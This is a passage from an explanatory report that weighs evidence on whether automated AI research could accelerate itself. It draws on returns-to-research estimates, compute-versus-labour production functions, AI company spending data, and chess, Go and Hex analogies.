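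All of these estimates also measure samples, but for automated research to speed itself up, training models or running the automated researchers has to take less compute. Chan and colleagues add that nobody knows whether research is similarly effective at reducing the compute needed to train models and the compute needed to run them.

### Taking out the contribution of hardware

Researchers had far more computation in 2019 than in 2015. If it helped them find better algorithms, an estimate based on the number of authors attributes to researchers some progress that came from the extra computation. This matters because when automated research speeds itself up through software alone, the number of automated researchers grows but the stock of machines doesn't.

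Ho and Whitfill correct for this by splitting research effort into labour, L, and experiment compute, K:

E = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

Ho and Whitfill set each input's exponent to its share of a laboratory's spending because, in a competitive market, a laboratory would spend more on whichever input contributed more. In 2024 OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute was 59% of the total. Compute's share rises to about 75% if the calculation leaves out non-research staff and includes research staff's company stock and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, roughly two-thirds, as the exponent for compute.

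With K fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%. The feedback is therefore a third as strong, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of r by three. The central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and at those values the loop no longer accelerates. The top of the interval for reinforcement learning falls to 0.9, and the top of the interval for language models is just above 1.

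They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general tripled. By the formula above, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r is about 0.96, or 0.32 after dividing by three. This method avoids the problem of counting authors, but it ignores what OpenAI learned from researchers elsewhere.

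A similar calculation for games suggests that the correction may be too small. If experiment compute in reinforcement learning grew as fast as the number of frames in the largest Atari projects, which doubled every 7 months, then total effort doubled about every 9 months, much faster than the number of authors. In that case, r would be 0.8 before the correction and below 0.3 after it. The largest projects probably grew faster than ordinary experiments, so these values of r are likely to be too low.

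Some software improvements also work well only with more hardware. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. They conclude that r would be lower than the historical estimates if compute stopped growing or grew slowly.

### The case for a higher value

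In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson reach a more favourable conclusion. They think the evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up AI progress. Both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which takes a similar view, so the report and the paper aren't independent assessments.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r might be higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements after pre-training, including better tools and software for AI agents. A shortage of experiment compute might also matter less than past spending suggests, if researchers learn to use compute more efficiently or move to ideas that need little or no testing. Dividing by three assumes that AI systems doing research would be no better than people have been at making these changes.

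Ho and Whitfill think the true returns may be higher than their estimate from OpenAI data. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI in both staff and compute, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r. They add that the difference may be small if ideas from outside the big companies often don't work at the scale of a frontier model.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the exponent on labour. With an uncorrected r of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, the loop accelerates only if that exponent is above about 0.63, nearly twice the one-third that Ho and Whitfill take from OpenAI's budget. We can't tell from past data whether the exponent would stay at one-third if researchers became plentiful while compute stayed scarce, because that depends on how well labour can replace compute.

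### Experiments instead of more statistics

Ho and Whitfill argue that little more can be learned from the existing data, and they propose experiments to collect new data. To find out how much compute contributes to research, they would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much progress each one made. Random assignment would remove the problem that promising projects tend to attract both more people and more compute.

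They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones, compute would be less of an obstacle. Other experiments would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. If most past gains came from data, a loop that improves algorithms might produce smaller gains, although AI systems could also help produce and filter data.

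Games would be a good place to start because the experiments take relatively little compute. Dorner had to rely on published curves, so he couldn't adjust the settings of older algorithms. A laboratory could give every algorithm since DQN the same compute and tuning and measure how many frames each needs. The Rainbow results suggest that some of the apparent progress would disappear. Repeating the comparison at several compute budgets would show how much of the rest depended on better hardware.

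Such experiments couldn't settle what happens at the frontier. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an improvement at that scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. One reader of their proposal doubted that it was the right approach and suggested studying the real tasks that AI systems would have to take over, and whether those systems are getting better at the things that limit them, such as learning from little data and continuing to learn on the job.

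## Do returns in games tell us about returns in research?

Slow gains from compute in games suggest a limit on automated algorithm research only if skill at research grows in the same way. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that computing power and chess algorithms have both improved exponentially since the 1980s, while the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen only linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, the post argues, exponentially smarter machines would be only linearly better designers. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is barely faster than linear growth. The post says we can't know whether machine design is like chess, but calls it very plausible.

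The inference depends on a straight line in Elo being a sign of fading returns, and on research being enough like a game for the comparison to hold. It also leaves out that a huge number of AI researchers could make up for slow gains in each one's skill.

### What a straight line in Elo means

The odds that a player beats an opponent rated d points lower are 10^(d/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 400 gives 10 to 1. If a program's rating rises by the same number of points each year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

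For example, Rebel 6, one of the strongest chess programs of the 1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a PC from 1994. Stockfish 13, from 2021, has a rating of about 3,630 on a PC from 2020. The gap of 1,215 points gives Stockfish odds of about 1,100 to 1, so the odds doubled roughly every two and a half years for 25 years.

But the odds can grow exponentially and still grow more slowly than the computing power used. On a modern machine, where it can examine about 200 times as many positions per move, Rebel gains only 274 Elo points, which multiplies its odds by 4.8. Returns to computing power in chess therefore diminish steeply whether we measure skill in Elo or in odds, whereas in Jones's Hex study they diminished only when measured in Elo.

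Neither scale measures how much more research a more skilled system would do. An elasticity also compares percentage changes, and Elo has no natural zero, so "10% more Elo" means nothing. Cunningham and colleagues face the same problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They use the exponential of the index to measure capability, much as we can turn Elo into odds. They point out that this choice doesn't affect their condition for acceleration, because the units of capability cancel out.

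Suppose AI researchers had Elo ratings, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, raised their rating by 66 points, the gain from doubling compute in Connect Four. A 66-point gain is the same as a 46% improvement in the odds of winning. If returns to research, r, are exactly 1, this improvement has to more than double research effort for the loop to accelerate. We can't learn from Connect Four how much the improvement would increase research effort.

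CITP's equation builds in an answer to that question, because it assumes that a designer adds a certain number of points of intelligence per year. If instead a designer with an intelligence of 10 raised machines' intelligence by 10% a year, one with 100 by 20%, and one with 1,000 by 30%, each tenfold gain would arrive sooner than the last, even though design skill would still rise only with the logarithm of intelligence.

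### Old chess programs on new machines

The straight line for chess also combines progress in machines with progress in programs. We can separate the two by running old and new programs on the same machine. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal modern hardware, Rebel 6 drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 941 points behind. Better programs therefore account for about 941 of the 1,215 points, and faster machines account for the remaining 274, or 23%.

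Over a shorter period, the split is more even. Between 2013 and 2021, PCs at a broadly similar price became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. That extra speed is worth 189 points to Stockfish 3, the 2013 version. This is half the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on a rating list that covers many programs, but only 30% of the gap in the developers' own tests of one version against another. (The gap is 379 points on the list and 631 in the developers' tests, or odds of 9 to 1 and 38 to 1, so an Elo gap also depends on who plays whom.)

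We can also compare the programs by giving the new one less computation. Stockfish 13 examining 20,000 positions per move plays about as well as Rebel examining 16 million, or 800 times as many. Rebel could examine about 90,000 per move on its 1994 PC. Stockfish would therefore match Rebel running on a modern machine while examining fewer positions than Rebel could in 1994.

The estimate is much larger if we compare the programs at Stockfish 13's full strength. Rebel would need about 80 million times as much computation to reach that level if every 200-fold increase kept adding 274 points, and probably more, because its gains shrink as it searches further. The same research made chess programs 800 times or at least 80 million times more efficient, depending on the level of play at which we compare them. For the two versions of Stockfish, both methods give a factor of about 30.

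A flat hardware curve can therefore make progress in algorithms look larger. If extra compute barely improves an old program, even a modest improvement in the program matches the gain from an enormous amount of extra compute. This doesn't help the loop accelerate, because the flat curve increases the number of doublings of A that researchers get for their effort but reduces the skill gained from each doubling by the same proportion.

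These chess results are rough, since they come from fast games and one comparison of Stockfish versions used only ten games. They also concern computation during play, whereas A measures savings in training compute. But they show that researchers kept making large gains in a domain where returns to hardware were poor.

### What Yudkowsky and his critics made of the evidence

Yudkowsky lists the record of chess programs among the evidence people have cited about returns to intelligence. The "fizzle" position he describes rests on the same idea as CITP's argument. Suppose an AI system does w units of work to improve itself and gains log(w). If it adds that gain to its work, the next result is log(w + log(w)). With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first result is 6.908 and the second is 6.915, so reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing.

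His main reply draws on human evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, but the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the gain in intelligence didn't require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%. If more thinking had brought little benefit, evolution would have favoured a smaller brain that saved the energy. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better mental algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

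However, much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which let people build up knowledge over generations, a gain that a species can only make once. Yudkowsky strongly doubts that humans have already passed every such important threshold, but he admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such claims. He also attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, whereas *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* mentions newer arguments that larger brains mattered more. The evolutionary record is a reason to doubt that all returns to intelligence look like those in chess, but it doesn't give a value for r.

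The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. CITP puts it on people who expect an explosion, because their view requires machine design to have an unusually strong feedback loop. Yudkowsky thinks the alternatives to an explosion look simpler only because nobody has defended them in as much depth, and he knew of no serious, lengthy defence of the fizzle.

### Which parts of research resemble a game

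A game-playing program can practise millions of times in an exact simulator, where each game ends with a definite result and the goal never changes. Some algorithm research has almost the same advantages. An agent that writes kernels for a chip can check that a new kernel gives the right output, time it and try again. Raising a score on a fixed benchmark is similar if each run is short.

Choosing which question to study is very different from playing a game. A researcher may work on the answer for months before getting any score, and a successful experiment may turn out to be about something unimportant. A new network design may also do badly in a small test and well in a large one, or the reverse.

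The best defence of the comparison with games is that automated algorithm research may need only skill at tasks that, like games, are easy to check in order to speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues separate a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow one appears in their condition for acceleration. AI systems could therefore improve algorithms faster and faster while making slow progress at work that is harder to check. For instance, ordinary scaling might be enough for them to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data held back their other abilities.

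But a loop that runs only on easily checked work may miss the discoveries that would keep it going. Cunningham and colleagues think research agents may do well on benchmarks but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments, and at vaguer abilities such as "taste". They also allow that an agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might find a highly sample-efficient algorithm that lets models keep learning after deployment.

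The evidence they collect partly fits this division. According to the AI companies' own reports, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. A bug is usually easy to recognise once someone has fixed it, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

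By the Elo formula, a 64% win rate is a lead of 100 points. The rating depends on how often a player wins and leaves out how much each win is worth. If research were rated this way, a slightly better choice of experiment would count the same whether it saved a laboratory an afternoon or a year.

Even very game-like research doesn't guarantee an accelerating loop. Stockfish's developers get much clearer feedback than most researchers, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated an r of only 0.83 for Stockfish development.

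A game can also understate the returns to intelligence because play can only improve so far. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where extra intelligence is worth nothing once a player has solved the game. Players in Jones's study reached a similar limit when they played Hex perfectly. Algorithm research must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

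Research also has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky suggests judging whether thinking or equipment limits a field by looking at what happens at night. A laboratory that closes so its staff can sleep would make faster progress with researchers who never slept. Astronomers already schedule every minute of telescope time, so they would gain little from thinking twice as fast. AI laboratories run their expensive chips day and night, so they look more like observatories, where equipment is the limit.

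### How many weak researchers equal a strong one

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against "The World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and around 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them and a fifth player advised. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky uses the match to argue that people combine their abilities inefficiently, and he expects AI systems to combine theirs better.

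For AI systems, a similar measure is how much inference compute a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several techniques for exchanging training compute and inference compute. The table shows how much inference compute must increase to keep performance the same after a given cut in training compute, or the reverse.

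| Technique | Tested on | Change in inference compute | Change in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | Language | 5-fold | 16-fold |
| Removing unneeded connections from a trained network | Images | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Tree search, weak play | Hex | 40-fold | 10-fold |
| Tree search, strong play | Hex | 13-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | Code | 28-fold | 10-fold |
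| Many attempts, cheap to check | Code | 1,000,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

Only the tree-search results come from a game, and they extend Jones's work on Hex. So most of the evidence doesn't depend on games, though none of it comes from research tasks either. Games matter more to another of the paper's conclusions, that a developer can combine techniques to make larger trades, because the direct test of this used Hex.

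The results also show that repeated attempts help more when answers are easy to check. If a program can test every answer, a weak model can make up for a lot of missing skill by trying many times. The million-fold figure is an extrapolation in which Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence, however, and in an easier maths benchmark the extra attempts eventually stopped helping. If answers are hard to check, the model has to choose a few to submit, and because it chooses imperfectly, more attempts eventually add nothing. In Hex, the room to substitute extra computation for skill disappears as players approach perfect play.

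Overall, they estimate that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute. Newer models seem to fit this. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to compare models whose training compute differs by a factor of ten. To reach the same score, the model with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the other model needed. (MIRI puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) The gap in inference compute may be smaller, since a model with less training compute is often smaller and uses less compute per token.

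### From exchange rates to an exponent

Cunningham and colleagues use these exchange rates to estimate how much a better AI researcher is worth in extra copies. They write effective AI labour as

C^γ × K

where C is capability, K is the inference compute that runs the researchers, and γ is the quality-quantity exponent. If γ is large, a small gain in capability is worth many extra copies.

They put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, and we can reconstruct the arithmetic. They measure C as the exponential of the ECI, and estimate that a 1% increase in training compute raises C by about 6.5%. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies C by 10^6.5. If that gain in C is worth 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, then 10^(6.5γ) is between 10 and 100, so γ is between 1/6.5 and 2/6.5, or 0.15 and 0.31. At those values, one extra ECI point is worth about 16% to 36% more copies.

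The large value of 6.5 doesn't affect the strength of the loop, because it cancels when we multiply γ by the response of capability to A. This assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra training compute does. The product is between 1 and 2, so each doubling of A makes the AI workforce as productive as one with two to four times as many copies. The growth model of Chan, Winter and colleagues is at the bottom of this range, because its effective researchers increase in proportion to A.

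But running AI researchers is only part of the cost of research, so we also have to multiply by its share of research spending. With an r of 1.4, the loop accelerates only if that share is above 36% at the top of the range, or above 71% at the bottom. No laboratory has published this share.

The range for γ depends on where a laboratory starts. Villalobos and Atkinson also estimate that cutting inference compute to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, γ would be between 0.08 and 0.15, and each doubling of A would be worth at most a doubling of the number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues add that their calculation combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

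The formula also assumes a constant exchange rate, but Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that the trade-off usually holds only within a few orders of magnitude. Outside that range, extra copies are no longer a good substitute for a better model.

### What ten times as much effective compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the value of better researchers directly, starting from AI systems that already match top human experts. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute would buy all of the following at once:

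- three times as many copies
- copies that each work 1.25 times as fast
- a rank among human professionals that is 20 times better, or a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability

A 20-fold better rank would turn the 1,000th best software engineer into the 50th best. If a system is already the best, Greenblatt imagines the same improvement as choosing the best person from 20 Earths. He prefers standard deviations for predicting progress far above the human range, because he thinks ranks make it look too slow. For instance, he thinks the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

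His figure of about one standard deviation comes mainly from language models. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, effective compute grew perhaps 10- to 30-fold. Scores on human exams rose by between 0.5 standard deviations (on the SAT, an American college admission test) and 1.9 (on AP calculus). Each successive OpenAI reasoning model also improved by about one standard deviation at competitive programming and mathematics.

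Go suggests a much higher figure. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved from about 2,400 Elo to 4,000. Greenblatt estimates that this moved it from around the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best, a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations from less than three times the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute would add about four standard deviations.

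That rate is probably too high. It is about 3,700 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, more than seven times Jones's slope for Hex. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in a single training run can mislead about speed, and that a larger version of AlphaGo Zero apparently needed more compute to reach the same ratings. The gain might also be closer to one standard deviation without search during play. Even with these corrections, the evidence from Go doesn't suggest slower progress through the human range than the evidence from language models does.

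Greenblatt thinks the best research scientist at an AI company is much better than the median one, so he doesn't expect the extra research gained from each standard deviation of ability to disappear as soon as AI systems pass the best human. The gains could still fall steeply a little beyond that level, where there are no people to compare with. He thinks top researchers are better partly because they get more out of the same experiment compute, which would matter most if automated researchers had far more ideas than they could test.

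## Would a fixed supply of experiment compute cap the speed-up?

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers would have far more ideas than it could test. No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a learning algorithm will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. If each comparison takes 1% of the laboratory's monthly compute, it can make 100 comparisons a month, however many researchers it has.

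*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) presents the objection as an exchange between a sceptic and an advocate. The sceptic says that researchers can make better use of their compute, but only up to a limit. The advocate replies that progress would still be very fast once they reached that limit. The sceptic answers that it would then slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

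### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. About $500 million of the research and development compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The other $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of all its compute spending, paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models it never released. The estimate comes from documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates "training" from "research".

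Two smaller Chinese developers published comparable figures when they sold shares to the public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate the share of each company's research and development compute that went to final training runs:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
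| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are very uncertain. Denain and Wu had to guess the training cost of one of MiniMax's video models, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. The figures also measure spending, and experiments yield less computation per dollar than final runs because chips sit idle between runs and some jobs fail. Automated researchers might recover part of that lost time.

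Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That figure includes final training runs, so the share for experiments must be lower. Anthropic treats its machines as one shared pool, so a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

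The supply of compute is currently growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But if automated researchers made a decade's progress in a few months, new chips would arrive too slowly to matter much, so forecasters usually hold compute constant.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For algorithm research it is

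Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in algorithms, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. We measure all three relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α is the percentage by which the pace would rise today if compute rose by 1%. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when ρ is positive and complements when ρ is negative, in which case σ is below 1 and a shortage of one input makes the other much less useful.

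Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace. That is 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 4 times at ρ = −0.5. The table shows how the pace approaches the ceiling as labour grows.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
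|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |

These rows are very hard to tell apart using ordinary data. If labour doubles, the pace rises by 41% when ρ is 0, 40% when it is −0.2 and 38% when it is −0.4. A study would have to measure the effect of extra labour to within a percentage point or two to distinguish a ceiling of 6 from one of 32, or from no ceiling.

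The ceiling is also sensitive to α, which Davidson considers less important than ρ and keeps at 0.5. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the share that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. With a weight of one-third, it rises to 243.

The ceiling applies to research effort, and ideas still get harder to find. Suppose a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers from the first day, with ρ at −0.2. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency, A, has a doubling time of 4.5 months today, and that each doubling takes about 1.65 times as much work as the one before. (This is the version of Chan and colleagues' example with λ = 1 and r = 1.39.) The first doubling would take about four days. The laboratory would complete eight doublings in the first year, compared with two for today's workforce, but fewer than one and a half in the second year.

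A self-improvement loop can also stop accelerating long before it nears the ceiling. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labour raises the pace by 0.5% today. At ρ = −0.2, that falls to 0.39% once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.2% once it has grown a thousandfold. To accelerate, the loop therefore needs an r above 2 at the start, above 2.6 after the tenfold increase and above 5 after the thousandfold one. The central estimates of r from past research were between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut to r is the same kind of correction with ρ at 0, where the correction stays constant. They also point out that if sustained growth strictly requires both inputs, research effort eventually rises only in proportion to compute, and the loop can't accelerate at any r.

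All of this assumes that the compute needed for an experiment stays the same as algorithms improve.

### Why estimates from other industries are weak evidence

Epoch AI's researchers, who raised the objection in this form, illustrated it with an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that if the same value held for AI research, self-improvement would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

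He gives several reasons to put little weight on these numbers. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Most also measure what happens within a year or so, and estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well at first, but later invent production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might adjust in days or weeks.

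The estimates are also based on the number of workers and don't account for workers becoming smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. A sixfold speed-up would already exceed the ceiling at ρ = −0.4. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but unlike the factory estimates, they concern AI research.

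### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI companies themselves. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of compute and researchers that will do the research it wants. In that case

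ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is a researcher's wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, companies buy more of it per researcher, and the size of this response reveals σ.

Suppose wages stay the same and the price of compute falls to a tenth. If σ is 0.5, companies buy about three times as much compute per researcher, so they spend less on it. If σ is 2, they buy 100 times as much and spend ten times more. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, so the estimate of σ was high, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34, or 0.66 including uncertainty about the data). On this estimate, labour can replace compute, so a fixed supply of compute would not cap the speed-up.

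But an experiment may be informative only if it is reasonably large compared with the model the company wants to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. A near-frontier experiment becomes more expensive when the compute needed to train a frontier model grows faster than the price of compute falls. If compute costs a tenth as much but a frontier model takes 1,000 times as much compute to train, an experiment at 1% of frontier size costs 100 times as much as before.

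In this version, companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to an input that was becoming more expensive, as we'd expect if they couldn't do without it. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 including uncertainty about the data. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows, so with a fixed number of experiments, research could go no faster than it does today.

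Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different parts of the data and different prices. The standard errors in brackets do not include the allowance for uncertain data.

| Data used | σ, labour and compute | σ, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
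| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the differences in the middle column affect whether there is a ceiling. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell below 1, which brings the ceiling back. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325 times today's pace, but this estimate of σ is close enough to 1 that there might be no ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1.

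The results for near-frontier experiments have a more basic problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this assumption keeps the number constant. Companies then appear to run the same number of experiments no matter how expensive they become, which pushes the estimate of σ towards zero. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

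The one-third ratio also looks far too low if training compute means the final runs of released models, which is how they measured it. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on those runs. The error doesn't matter if the actual ratio stayed constant within each company, but nobody has published how it changed over the decade.

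Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They note that the version with plain compute has better data, but that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its result. They warn that their data cover only four companies, that they had to guess many of the wages, and that they treat all researchers as equally skilled. Their results do show that σ depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

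### Whether labour or compute is scarce today

The ceiling of 32 depends on labour and compute mattering equally at the moment. Equal weights would be wrong for a company with OpenAI's machines but only one slow-thinking researcher, because it would gain almost nothing from more compute. If it used them anyway, measuring its own labour and compute as 1, the same formula would imply that unlimited labour could speed it up at most 32-fold. Hiring OpenAI's staff would probably help it more than that.

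Laboratories pay very high salaries to attract good researchers and also compete for chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand from customers than its compute could serve. Both inputs therefore seem valuable at the margin, which is some evidence for roughly equal weights. But the evidence is too rough to distinguish a weight of one-half from a weight of two-thirds, and that difference alone cuts the ceiling to about a quarter.

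History gives a better test. By one critic's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, while the number of people working at the frontier grew by three or four orders of magnitude. If ρ is −0.4 and both inputs have equal weight now, the formula implies that compute was so scarce at the start of that period that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 2%. This is hard to believe, so it is evidence against a strongly negative ρ for plain compute. It is much weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because the number that a laboratory can run has probably changed far less.

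### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is also rather unlikely, because he and AI researchers he has talked to think abundant labour could find many ways to use compute more efficiently. It could optimise every layer of the software, come up with better ideas, design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save on machines. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, though he says a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

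Several of these savings are a kind of sample efficiency, with the researcher as the learner and each experiment as a sample. A researcher who learns twice as much from every experiment needs half the compute to reach the same conclusion. In the production function, this has the same effect as doubling K, so it doubles the ceiling. If AI researchers learned ten times as much from each unit of compute as people do, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would rise from 32 to 320 times today's pace.

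Suppose a laboratory has 64 ideas and testing each one fully takes one unit of compute. It could spend 64 units and test them all. Or it could run every test for an eighth of its length, which takes 8 units, and finish only the best eight, which takes another 7. The second approach uses 15 units in total, less than a quarter as much.

Stopping experiments early works only if early results predict later ones. In Zheng and colleagues' Craftax runs, a larger and a smaller network traded the lead twice, so a researcher who stopped at the wrong point would have discarded the better one.

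The amount a researcher can learn from each experiment is also limited. If exactly one of 1,000 proposed changes works, finding it could take up to 999 runs when testing one change at a time, but only ten if each run tests half of the remaining changes together. This assumes that the useless changes don't interfere with the good one. If each run gives only a yes or a no, no method can reliably use fewer than ten. Real experiments give more information than that, but the compute needed for research can't fall to zero as long as ideas need testing.

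Whitfill and Wu represent part of this saving with a number, x, for how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000, and researchers can run 1,000 small experiments with the compute for one full-size experiment. But a constant x doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. Human researchers already extrapolate from small runs, so AI researchers would have to get steadily better at it for research to keep speeding up.

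AI copies would also have to learn much of their judgement about which experiments are worth running from experiments. Working in parallel, they could collect more research experience in a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, and a sample-efficient learner would need less of it. But this judgement goes out of date as the field moves on, so the copies would keep needing results from new experiments near the frontier, where compute is most limited.

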